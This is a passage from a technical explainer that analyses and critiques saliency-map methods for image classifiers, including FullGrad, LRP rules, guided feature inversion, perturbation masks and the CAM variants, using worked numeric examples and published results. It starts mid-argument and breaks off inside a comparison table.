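The second term is the sum of each unit's bias times the gradient that reaches it. Gradient times input leaves this term out. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and the whole output of 1 comes from the constant at the front. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that in a network w₁ · relu(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, changing b₁ shifts every output but never changes the gradient.

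They prove that no map with one score per input can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Completeness means that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same throughout any region where the network is linear. Even a linear model with D inputs has D weights plus a bias, and D scores can't represent all of them.

Integrated gradients gives up weak dependence to satisfy completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The second formula applies at both (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), and it gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂. Integrated gradients scores x₁ and x₂ at 10 and 6 for the first point, but at 2.5 and 3.5 for the second.

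The proposed solution, full gradients, scores both pixels and units. The unit scores come from the biases, and in a convolutional layer they form a grid like the activations. The heatmap version, FullGrad, takes the absolute values of these bias scores, rescales each channel to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, and adds all the channels to the gradient-times-input map.

The formula is exact, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a numerical check in which its two sides differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵. The formula also accounts for the whole output, including what the biases would produce for an all-zero image, whereas integrated gradients explains only the change from its baseline, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. The heatmap is not exact, because after rescaling and taking absolute values, its values no longer add up to the output.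 According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the implementation also drops the biases of the fully connected layers.

The bias term gives limited information about the intermediate layers. Its total is f(x) − ∇ₓf · x, which depends only on the function, so equivalent networks have the same total. Only the way that total is divided among units depends on how the network implements the function. In the networks f and g above, the biases contribute −1 in both, at the second layer in f and at the first in g.

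Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, questions whether biases improve heatmaps. At any layer, the network's output can be split into activation times gradient at that layer plus the bias terms from the layers above. This gives two candidate maps per layer, one from activations and one from biases. To compare them, Grabska-Barwińska removed pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranked lowest, until the predicted class changed. The better the map, the more pixels can be removed before this happens. In VGG-16, the activation maps did better than the bias maps at every layer. Adding up the activation maps of just the top three layers beat FullGrad, although this version of FullGrad, unlike the original, merged the bias terms by layer. Adding the gradient-times-input map made the result worse.

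Grabska-Barwińska also tried removing the biases. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most of the older networks but ruined networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales activations and adds constants of its own. When Grabska-Barwińska shrank the biases gradually during further training, one of these networks, ResNet-50, kept more than 99% of its performance. Its best heatmaps did not improve, even though gradient times input now added up exactly to the network's output. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that FullGrad works because it combines many layers, and that accounting exactly for the output contributes little.

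The comparison of maps supports this conclusion better than the retraining does, because the retrained ResNet-50 is a different network. In the original, for a picture of a gazelle with a class score of 18.3, the activation terms added up to a negative number at many layers, so the biases above those layers must have supplied more than the whole score. ResNet-50 can learn to do without biases, but the original relied on them heavily. The result is mixed for claim (1), since it favours using intermediate activations but weakens the argument that heatmaps need the bias terms.

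### Rules that lose the later layers

Some back-propagation methods lose much more than the gradient does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) provide part of the evidence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmap with the original after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what those layers learned. They also compared the maps of a network trained on correct labels with those of one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

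Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from deep feature maps, passed. Guided back-propagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. Their maps still looked like the original bird after several blocks had been randomised, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided back-propagation maps identical even when early layers were randomised. After they corrected it, the maps still did not change when the last layer was randomised.

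Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in most methods that alter the back-propagation rule, and they proved why it occurs in one large group. That group uses the z⁺-rule, a form of LRP that divides each unit's relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively. The rule looks informative on the two small networks. In A, the first hidden unit passes its relevance of 2 to x₁ and the second passes its relevance of 1 to x₂, so the scores are 2 and 1. In B, the scores are 3 and 0. By breaking implementation invariance, the rule exposes one of the two paths through which x₂ acts in A.

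In a deep network this sensitivity fades. The z⁺-rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. The theorem concerns a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … of such matrices that approaches a limit, where the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the whole sequence is then a matrix of rank one:

A₁A₂A₃ … = c γᵀ.

Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), which is the vector c times a number. The choice of class enters only through the starting vector v, so it can change only that number. Heatmaps are normalised before display, so the heatmap looks the same whichever class is chosen.

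Two units per layer are enough to see the effect. Suppose each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the left unit has 67% of it after one layer, 51.9% after three and 50.2% after five. If it all starts on the right unit, the left unit has 33%, 48.1% and 49.8% after the same numbers of layers. Negative matrix entries would prevent this averaging, which is why the ordinary gradient doesn't converge in the same way.

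Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect, using 200 ImageNet photographs for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They ran three tests:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.
- They repeated the randomisation check. The affected methods' maps stayed nearly the same even after convolutional layers had random weights.
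- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors and sent both down. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity of the two vectors rose to at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the z⁺-rule brought the median to within a millionth of 1.

In one VGG-16 example, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were practically identical.

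DeepLIFT was the only modified rule Sixt and colleagues tested that avoided the problem. It propagates differences between the image and a reference input, and it keeps positive and negative relevance separately. At each layer, negative relevance that passes through a negative weight joins the positive part, so the two can influence each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. ε-LRP also avoids the problem because it amounts to gradient times input. A popular combination uses ε-LRP's rule for the fully connected layers and a z⁺-type rule for the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, this combination let the later layers change the brightness of whole regions but not the details within them. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localises objects well only with carefully chosen rules. The problem persists in SplitLRP, a variant that *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces. Its maps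 kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 had received random weights.

### What the insensitive maps may still show

A map that fails a randomisation check can still be useful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided back-propagation and several forms of LRP predicted the effect of blurring image regions better than gradients or integrated gradients did. They give two reasons why the check can mislead. First, noise helps a method pass, because the check looks for maps that differ before and after randomisation, and two unrelated noisy maps differ greatly. Second, the check leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it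 dark both before and after randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task. Guided back-propagation passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label.

These points weaken the randomisation check more than they weaken the comparison between classes, which leaves the network intact and changes only the class being explained. The same pixels may be irrelevant to both classes, but the evidence for a cat should still differ somewhere from the evidence for a spaniel.

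Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend the maps by reinterpreting them. They show that guided back-propagation, the z⁺-rule and some related methods all drop terms from the backward signal, which brings it closer to the layer's activations. For a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction, they prove that the result is approximately the input image. Under further conditions, a signal that matches the activations at one layer produces a better match at the layer below. Randomising the weights in later layers doesn't disturb this process, so the maps persist. On this view, the maps show which input information the network used and are not importance scores.

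To support this account over the one by Sixt and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues deleted weights instead of randomising them. When only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer remained, the maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps do respond to later layers, but the result may also be compatible with Sixt and colleagues' account. Sixt and colleagues note that convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image than within one position, so deleting nearly all the inputs from some regions could darken those parts of the map.

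The comparison between random and trained networks is better evidence. The maps reproduced most of the picture when the weights were random, but with trained weights they kept the bird's outline and lost leaves and branches. Zheng and colleagues also fed guided back-propagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier. The original prediction was more likely to be correct when the network responded similarly to the map and the photograph.

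These results support the view that the maps show what information passes through a network's active units, which doesn't establish that the network used it. A map that hardly changes between "cat" and "spaniel" can show what information reached the later layers, but not which part of it determined the choice between the two labels.

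## How does guided feature inversion turn a deep representation into a heatmap?

In guided feature inversion, Du and colleagues look for a small part of an image that produces almost the same activations at a deep layer as the whole image, even when everything else is blurred. That part is a first heatmap, which a second search then adjusts to one class.

Ordinary feature inversion, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's work, finds an image x* whose deep activations match those of the original image x. One could then score each pixel by its relative change, (x − x*)/x. Du and colleagues rejected this approach because neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture could get very different scores. This is unsurprising because many images produce nearly the same deep activations, and the search returns only one of them.

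They therefore allow only blends of the original with a background image p:

Φ(x, m) = x ⊙ m + p ⊙ (1 − m).

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the background. Du and colleagues considered a uniform grey, random noise and a blurred copy of the image as backgrounds, and used the blurred copy in their experiments. The search now adjusts the mask instead of the pixels, and the mask can serve as the heatmap. It minimises

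‖h(Φ(x, m)) − h(x)‖² + α · mean(m),

where h(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer. Keeping the whole image makes the first term zero but the second as large as possible, so the search should settle on a small region that preserves most of the activations. Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks involve a similar trade-off, but they act on the probability of one class. Here the target is a whole layer, which in the network VGG-19 means 25,088 numbers.

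### Building the mask from channels

A mask with a free value for every pixel can still break up into scattered patches that push the image away from anything natural. To prevent this, Du and colleagues build the mask from the channels of a deep layer:

m = Σ ω_i A_i, with every ω_i ≥ 0.

A_i is the i-th channel's grid of activations on the original image, and ω_i is its weight. The method rescales the weighted sum to run from 0 to 1, then enlarges it to the size of the image. It also replaces the penalty on the mask's area with a penalty on the sum of the weights, γ · Σ ω_i. This should leave only a few channels in use, on the assumption that a few parts are enough to depict an object.

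Rescaling lets the search reduce the penalty without shrinking the mask, a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose one channel has an activation of 8 on a zebra, another has 6 on an elephant, and both are zero elsewhere. With weights of 0.1, the weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.6, which become 1 and 0.75 after rescaling. Weights of 0.01 give the same mask with a tenth of the penalty. Nothing in the final formula limits the mask's area directly.

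Because the highest value always becomes 1, the map also can't be blank, even for an object that isn't in the picture. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a second network to produce masks, and avoided this problem by giving it a false label in 30% of the training cases and penalising any mask it produced for them. When asked for an Irish setter in a picture without one, the trained network produced no mask.

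### The two searches

For VGG-19, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the original image through the network and store two sets of activations. One is from pool5, the last pooling layer, with 512 channels of 7 by 7. The other is from conv5_4, the convolutional layer just before it, with 512 channels of 14 by 14.
2. Set all 512 channel weights to 0.1, and blur the image to obtain the background.
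3. Build the mask from the conv5_4 channels, blend the image with the background, and run the blend as far as pool5. Adjust the weights to bring the activations closer to the stored ones, and set any negative weight to zero. Do this 10 times.
4. Starting from the resulting weights, take 70 more steps with a formula that involves the class.

The formula in step 4 is

−f_c(Φ(x, m)) + λ · f_c(Φ(x, 1 − m)) + δ · Σ ω_i,

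where f_c is the network's probability for class c. The first term rewards a high probability when the network sees the selected region. The second punishes a high probability when it sees only the rest. Du and colleagues set λ and δ to 1 and γ to 10, after tuning on part of the ImageNet training data.

With equal weights, the first mask is the rescaled sum of all the channels, a map of where the layer is active. The search can't move very far from this mask, because the optimiser, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The rate starts at 0.01 in both searches and halves every 10 steps in the second, so a weight can move by roughly 0.1 in the first search and 0.2 in the second. That is enough to switch a channel off or make it several times stronger, but the result probably still depends a good deal on the starting point.

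A photograph of a zebra and an elephant shows what each search contributes. VGG-19 gave "African elephant" a probability of 95.3% and "zebra" 0.2%. After the first search, the mask covered both animals, because blurring either one would change the activations at pool5, and the formula penalises such changes whether or not they affect the class. The second search separated the animals, with the elephant map strongest on the head, ears and trunk, and the zebra map strongest on the striped body.

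The first search therefore shows what pool5 preserves rather than what the later layers use, although Du and colleagues also describe it as showing what is crucial to the network. The zebra map shows which region would support "zebra" if little else were visible, but it doesn't explain why the network gave that class a probability of only 0.2%.

### How well the maps find objects

The main experiment tested localisation on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, excluding 1,762 with poor annotations. Du and colleagues kept the pixels whose score exceeded a multiple of the map's average and drew the tightest box around them. They counted the box as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

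Du and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other methods' errors from earlier papers. According to Dabkowski and Gal, those errors are for a different network, GoogLeNet. The table adds two rows that Du and colleagues left out: excitation backprop, which passes relevance backwards much as LRP does, and a fixed box that covers the middle half of every image.

| Method | Network explained | Localisation error |
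|---|---|---|
| Trained mask network | GoogLeNet | 36.9% |
| Guided feature inversion | VGG-19 | 38.2% |
| Excitation backprop | GoogLeNet | 39.0% |
| Gradient | GoogLeNet | 41.7% |
| Guided back-propagation | GoogLeNet | 42.0% |
| Learned mask | GoogLeNet | 43.2% |
| Fixed box in the centre | none | 46.3% |
| CAM | GoogLeNet | 48.1% |
| LRP | GoogLeNet | 57.8% |

The difference between networks could easily account for the 0.8-point lead over excitation backprop. Fong and Vedaldi measured 38.7% for that method when they chose the threshold another way, which narrows the gap to half a point. The lead over the learned mask is larger, but it is weak evidence about which explanation is better, because Fong and Vedaldi didn't expect their small deletion masks to outline whole objects well.

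The comparison between layers is more informative, because it keeps the network and the method fixed. Du and colleagues built the mask from four different layers of VGG-19:

| Layer that supplies the channels | Grid | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| pool4 | 14 × 14 | 54.0% |
| conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 49.2% |
| conv5_4 | 14 × 14 | 38.2% |
| pool5 | 7 × 7 | 43.7% |

The first three layers have the same number of channels and equally coarse grids, yet their errors differ by up to 16 points, so coarseness alone can't explain the good result for conv5_4. Only the very end of the convolutional part has this advantage, since the masks from pool4 and conv5_3 did worse than the fixed central box. The error probably rises from conv5_4 to pool5 because max pooling makes the grid coarser and discards the exact position of each activation.

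A second test was the pointing game, which measures how often the highest point of a heatmap lies inside a labelled box for the class. Du and colleagues used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07, many of which show several kinds of object. They gave VGG-19 a new final layer for the 20 classes and trained only that layer. Guided feature inversion scored 0.547, against 0.550 for Grad-CAM, 0.531 for the gradient, and 0.483 for always pointing at the centre of the image. Guided feature inversion takes 80 optimisation steps and Grad-CAM needs a single backward pass, yet guided feature inversion did no better on this test, which depends most on telling classes apart.

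These scores aren't comparable with those in other papers. On the same test images, Fong and colleagues report 69.6% for always guessing the centre of the image. That guess doesn't depend on a network, so the two studies must have counted hits differently. Grad-CAM beat the centre guess by 17 points in the later study and by 7 in the earlier one.

Du and colleagues also tested the first search alone as a detector of foreground objects, on 5,000 images from the MSRA-B collection. It did slightly better than two of six existing detectors on both measures. On a graphics processor, the full method averaged 8.0 seconds per image for VGG-19, 6.4 for ResNet-18 and 4.8 for AlexNet. A trained mask network is much faster, at more than 100 images per second, but it needs separate training for every classifier.

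The evidence for robustness is a single image. A small, unnoticeable change made VGG-19 classify a trailer truck as a container ship, with a probability of 48.0%. With "trailer truck" as the target class, the method still marked the truck. Du and colleagues conclude that it is "quite robust", but one image can't support that, and they don't describe the map for "container ship", the class the network now predicted. A faithful map for that class might look different. Fong and Vedaldi used such differences to detect altered images, and a classifier trained on their masks could tell altered images from ordinary ones 93.6% of the time. Applying the masks to 5,000 altered images also restored the network's original label in 41% of cases.

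### How much of the method is perturbation?

Both searches run the network on partly blurred images, so the method doesn't avoid the unnatural inputs that are said to cause artefacts. The second search also uses the complementary image, in which the object is blurred and the rest is sharp, as in a perturbation method.

The first search offers some protection, because the blurred image has to produce activations close to those of the original. But the formula for the second search omits this requirement, so matching the deep layer affects the final heatmap only through the second search's starting weights. Du and colleagues don't report what happens without the first search.

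Without that requirement, the second formula closely resembles the one that Dabkowski and Gal used a year earlier. They also wanted a region that is enough for a confident classification and whose removal prevents a confident classification. The final stage is therefore a perturbation method with an unusual kind of mask.

In another example, from Dabkowski and Gal, an unrestricted mask changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the network no longer recognises the cat. Du and colleagues write that smoothness penalties and blurring gave only limited improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures and don't compare their mask with one made of free pixels. A simple check would be to test whether a mask still works with a different background. Fong and Vedaldi did this for 5,000 images and found that masks learned with blur also lowered the class score when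 the masked region was filled with a constant colour or noise.

Localisation scores can't replace such a check. In a photograph of chocolate sauce, Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar, and blurring the spoon did lower the network's chocolate sauce score more than blurring the jar. A localisation test could count this map as an error, although it describes the network correctly.

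### Smooth masks without deep features

If deep features are what keep masks free of artefacts, masks made without them should do clearly worse. Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations use no deep features. Their masks are smooth because each pixel takes the highest value contributed by any nearby point of a coarser mask, and each point's contribution fades gradually with distance. To fix the mask's area, they sort its values and compare them with a list of zeros and ones that has the desired share of ones.

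In the pointing game, these masks came close to Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC07, they scored 88.0% to Grad-CAM's 86.6% with VGG16, and 88.9% to its 90.4% with ResNet-50. On the harder COCO dataset, they trailed by 2.7 and 0.8 points. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, enlarging the visible region never lowered the class score, up to the size at which the score returned to its original value. Masks that exploited quirks of the network would probably have produced more erratic scores.

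Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, tested the protection more directly. Their method, I-GOS, improves on Fong and Vedaldi's search by following integrated gradients towards the fully blurred image, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. I-GOS relies on a smoothness penalty, random noise and low-resolution masks to avoid artefacts.

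The pointing game measures only localisation, so they rely mainly on two other tests. The deletion test blurs the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the class probability as more pixels are blurred, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. A mask that merely fools the network can do well on the deletion test, but restoring its pixels won't recover the prediction.

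| I-GOS on VGG-19 | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| Without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Removing the smoothness penalty from the detailed mask left the deletion score about the same but greatly reduced the insertion score, as expected if the mask had begun to fool the network. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, the mask without noise seems to have lowered the network's confidence just by breaking each leg. The same omissions did much less harm at 28 by 28, so low resolution provides a good part of the protection without any deep features.

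Qi and colleagues also compared methods at the same resolution, which separates the effect of deep features from that of a coarse grid. On a 14-by-14 grid for VGG-19, the results were:

| Method | Uses deep features | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | no | 0.175 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 0.153 | 0.594 |
| I-GOS | no | 0.121 | 0.639 |

Grad-CAM beat the older mask but lost to I-GOS, so a coarse mask doesn't need deep features to do well. The deletion test somewhat favours I-GOS, because I-GOS searches for masks that lower the class score, which is nearly what the test measures. But I-GOS also won on insertion, which it doesn't optimise in the same way. It usually works poorly when the network's confidence is below 1% or the prediction is wrong.

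The best evidence for the regularisation claim comes from Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *A Novel Visual Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks by Optimizing Activation Maps with Perturbation*. They ran the same two mask searches on 5,000 ImageNet images using Inception v3, with and without a Grad-CAM map as the starting point.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM alone | 17.9% | 66.0% |
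| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 12.7% | 49.2% |
| The same, starting from Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 62.6% |
| I-GOS | 8.8% | 57.3% |
| The same, starting from Grad-CAM | 9.0% | 65.5% |

Starting from deep features raised the insertion score by 13 points for one search and 8 for the other, and hardly changed the deletion score. Guided feature inversion similarly uses its first search to provide a starting point for the second. But Grad-CAM alone had a higher insertion score than either combination, so the searches may have just kept part of the starting map's advantage. A Grad-CAM map also contains information about the class, which the first search of guided feature inversion doesn't use. The gain may come from that information as much as from the smooth, object-like shape of the channels.

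Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than the one Du and colleagues made. Deep features effectively keep a mask search away from artefacts, and they can improve a search that has little other protection. Smoothness and a coarse grid can provide much of the same protection. None of the experiments tests guided feature inversion itself in this way.

### Optimising the channel weights for each image

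Later methods still chose channel weights by testing masked images, but dropped the inversion. One of these is Score-CAM, which Du and Hu, two of the inventors of guided feature inversion, worked on. It masks the image with one channel at a time and gives more weight to channels that keep the class score high. Because it measures each channel separately, it needs no optimisation, but it can't account for interactions between channels.

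Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, returned to optimising all the weights together for each image. Their mask is

S = Σ softmax(u)_k A_k,

where softmax turns the free numbers u into positive weights that add up to one. The method rescales and enlarges S, multiplies the image by it, and adjusts u to maximise the logit of the chosen class. This amounts to the first term of Du and colleagues' class formula, with a logit in place of the probability. Opti-CAM has no inversion stage, no term for the removed part and no penalty on area or weights. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) describes it as a combination of class activation maps and perturbation, which is also a fair description of guided feature inversion's second stage.

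Opti-CAM did extremely well on tests that resemble its own objective. When Zhang, Torres and colleagues masked ImageNet photographs with its maps, VGG16's class probability dropped by an average of 1.3%, compared with 14.2% for Grad-CAM and 43.0% for extremal perturbations. A small drop alone means little, because Fake-CAM, a trivial map that keeps almost the whole image, had a drop of only 0.5%. The researchers therefore also measured how much the probability rises, and Opti-CAM scored much higher than the other methods on that too.

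On the insertion and deletion tests, however, Opti-CAM did worse than both Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations with ResNet-50. Zhang, Torres and colleagues object that these tests favour small, compact maps. They may be right, but then Opti-CAM's worse results suggest that its maps are spread out, as one would expect from a search that doesn't have to keep the mask small.

The same study used the labelled object box itself as a heatmap for VGG16. The class probability fell by an average of 67.2% when the network was given only the inside of the box, and by 44.0% when it was given only the outside. Cutting out a rectangle creates unnatural edges, which may have affected the exact numbers, but the box would score perfectly on a localisation test and still poorly described what this network needed. Guided feature inversion's 38.2% error rate measures agreement with such boxes.

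*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) introduces ADAPT-CAM, which adapts its map to each image without a search by calculating channel weights and other settings from that image's gradients and activations. Like guided feature inversion and Opti-CAM, it applies a single weight to every position in a channel, even if the later layers use some positions and not others. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that maps built this way can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use.

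## How do class activation maps turn feature maps into a heatmap?

Class activation maps also add up the channels of a deep layer, but most of these methods calculate the channel weights directly instead of searching for them. Nearly all of them follow one formula:

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k).

Class activation methods multiply each feature map A_k of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, by its weight α_k for class c, then add the results at each position. A ReLU sets negative totals to zero, because they count as evidence against the class, and interpolation enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14, so the finished heatmap is interpolated from 196 numbers. The image and the network determine the feature maps, so the methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

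### Taking the weights from the classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the original method, CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. A year earlier, the same team had found object detectors in scene-classification networks, and they wanted to keep the location information that fully connected layers lose. They removed those layers from AlexNet, a VGG network and GoogLeNet, and added a convolutional layer followed by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. A single linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. CAM uses that layer's weights for a class as the α_k and leaves out the ReLU.

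A network with two positions, left and right, and two channels is enough to show the calculation. Suppose channel 1 has the activations (4, 0), channel 2 has (1, 3), and their weights for the class are 1 and 0.5. Both channels average 2, so the logit is 1 · 2 + 0.5 · 2 = 3. CAM applies the weights before averaging:

- left: 1 · 4 + 0.5 · 1 = 4.5
- right: 1 · 0 + 0.5 · 3 = 1.5

The mean of 4.5 and 1.5 is 3, which is the logit. This works for any such network because weighting and averaging are both linear, so their order doesn't matter:

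Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k,ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_k w_k A_k,ij.

Z is the number of positions, and the inner sum on the right is the map's value at position (i, j). The left position therefore supplies exactly three quarters of the logit. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average and set the final layer's bias to zero, so in their version the map's values add up to the logit.

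For a second class with weights −0.5 and 1, the same activations give a logit of 1 and the map (−1, 3). The peak moves to the right although the feature maps haven't changed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. Applying the ReLU to the map (−1, 3) gives (0, 3), whose mean is 1.5 instead of 1, so the rectified map no longer accounts exactly for the logit.

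CAM requires changing and retraining the network, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The drop was larger for AlexNet, whose error rose from 42.6% to 51.1% and fell to 44.9% only after Zhou and colleagues added two more convolutional layers.

When Zhou and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet with GoogLeNet, CAM had an error of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for the plain gradient. In the table by Du and colleagues, the plain gradient does better than CAM. Zhou and colleagues also counted an error when the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses, and they used a fixed threshold to draw the boxes. The ranking probably depends on such details as much as on the maps.

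### Using gradients as weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the same idea work without rebuilding the network. Their method runs the image forwards, sends the gradient of the class logit y_c back as far as the chosen layer, and averages it over each channel:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_k,ij.

In the two-position network, a small increase in either activation in channel 1 raises the channel's average by half as much, so the gradient is 0.5 at both positions. In channel 2 it is 0.25. The Grad-CAM map is therefore (2.25, 0.75), exactly half of the CAM, and the two are identical once each is scaled to a maximum of 1. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in average pooling and one linear layer, so for these networks Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same heatmap as CAM.

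Grad-CAM also works with networks that would have to be rebuilt for CAM, such as VGG-16. It located objects about as well on the original VGG-16 as CAM did on the rebuilt version (56.5% error against 57.2%), and the original made fewer classification errors (30.4% against 33.4%). Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than classes. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about pictures for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the hydrant's red base, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

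Removing the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0% in a simplified version of their test. They explain that negative values tend to belong to other objects in the picture. But replacing the gradients with their absolute values lowered the error slightly, to 58.2%, even though this treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Most ImageNet photographs show only one class of object, so the test hardly penalises a map for confusing classes.

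### When the later layers are more complicated

For the map to match the logit exactly, the later layers must give every position in a channel the same weight. Suppose the two-position network has no pooling, and its final layer has a separate weight for each activation. Channel 1 has weights of 0 on the left and 2 on the right, and channel 2 has 0.5 at both positions. The left position now contributes 0 · 4 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, and the right contributes 2 · 0 + 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, for a logit of 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights in each channel to get 1 and 0.5, and again returns (4.5, 1.5), which peaks on the left even though the left contributed less.

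Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid this by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

L_c = Σ_k (∂y_c/∂A_k) ⊙ A_k.

This is gradient times activation, and in the example it gives the correct (0.5, 1.5). Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM accounts exactly for the logit, apart from the bias, in any network with a single fully connected layer after the convolutions. If average pooling comes before that layer, HiResCAM is the same as CAM.

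Draelos and Carin compared the maps with hand-drawn object outlines. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines slightly more than HiResCAM's did, by 31.8% to 29.1% in one network and 29.4% to 28.9% in another. Grad-CAM scored higher even though it misrepresented the network's calculation, which is another reason not to judge faithfulness by localisation.

HiResCAM loses its guarantee when several layers with ReLUs follow the chosen one, as in VGG-16. It leaves out the share of the logit that belongs to the biases, and like other gradient methods it fails where the function is flat. Suppose the two-position network computes its logit from the channel averages F₁ and F₂ as

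2 − ReLU(2 − F₁ − 0.5 · F₂).

When both averages are 2, the ReLU's input is −1 and the logit is 2. A small change in either channel doesn't change the logit, so every gradient is zero and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM return a blank map. But if both channels were zero, the logit would fall to 0.

### Measuring what each channel does

Several methods avoid this problem by testing whole channels. In Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, the test consists of setting one channel at a time to zero and recording the share of the class score that disappears:

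α_k = (y_c − y_c without channel k) / y_c.

In the last example, removing channel 1 lowers the logit from 2 to 1, so channel 1 gets a weight of 0.5. Removing channel 2 leaves the logit at 2, because channel 1 alone is enough to produce it, so channel 2 gets a weight of 0. Channel 2 alone would raise the logit from 0 to 1, but removing channels one at a time can't detect this overlap.

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, use Shapley values from game theory to divide credit for the logit among the channels. They start with every channel at zero, restore the channels one by one, and record how much each raises the logit. A channel's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the example, channel 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, averaging 1.5. Channel 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second,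 averaging 0.5. The two values sum to the full logit of 2.

With 512 channels, there are too many orders to try them all, so Jung and Oh sampled some at random. They measured how much the class probability fell when they masked the image with the resulting heatmap. Sampling 100 orders instead of 1 reduced this drop from 22.9% to 16.7% on PASCAL VOC, but only from 28.2% to 27.5% on ImageNet.

Their faster method, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT to approximate the values in one backward pass. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient of a ReLU with the ratio between the total changes in its output and its input. Here the ReLU's input falls from 2 to −1 and its output falls from 2 to 0, so the ratio is 2/3 where the gradient was 0. The methods compare as follows:

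| Method | Weight of channel 1 | Weight of channel 2 | Map (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | (2, 0) |
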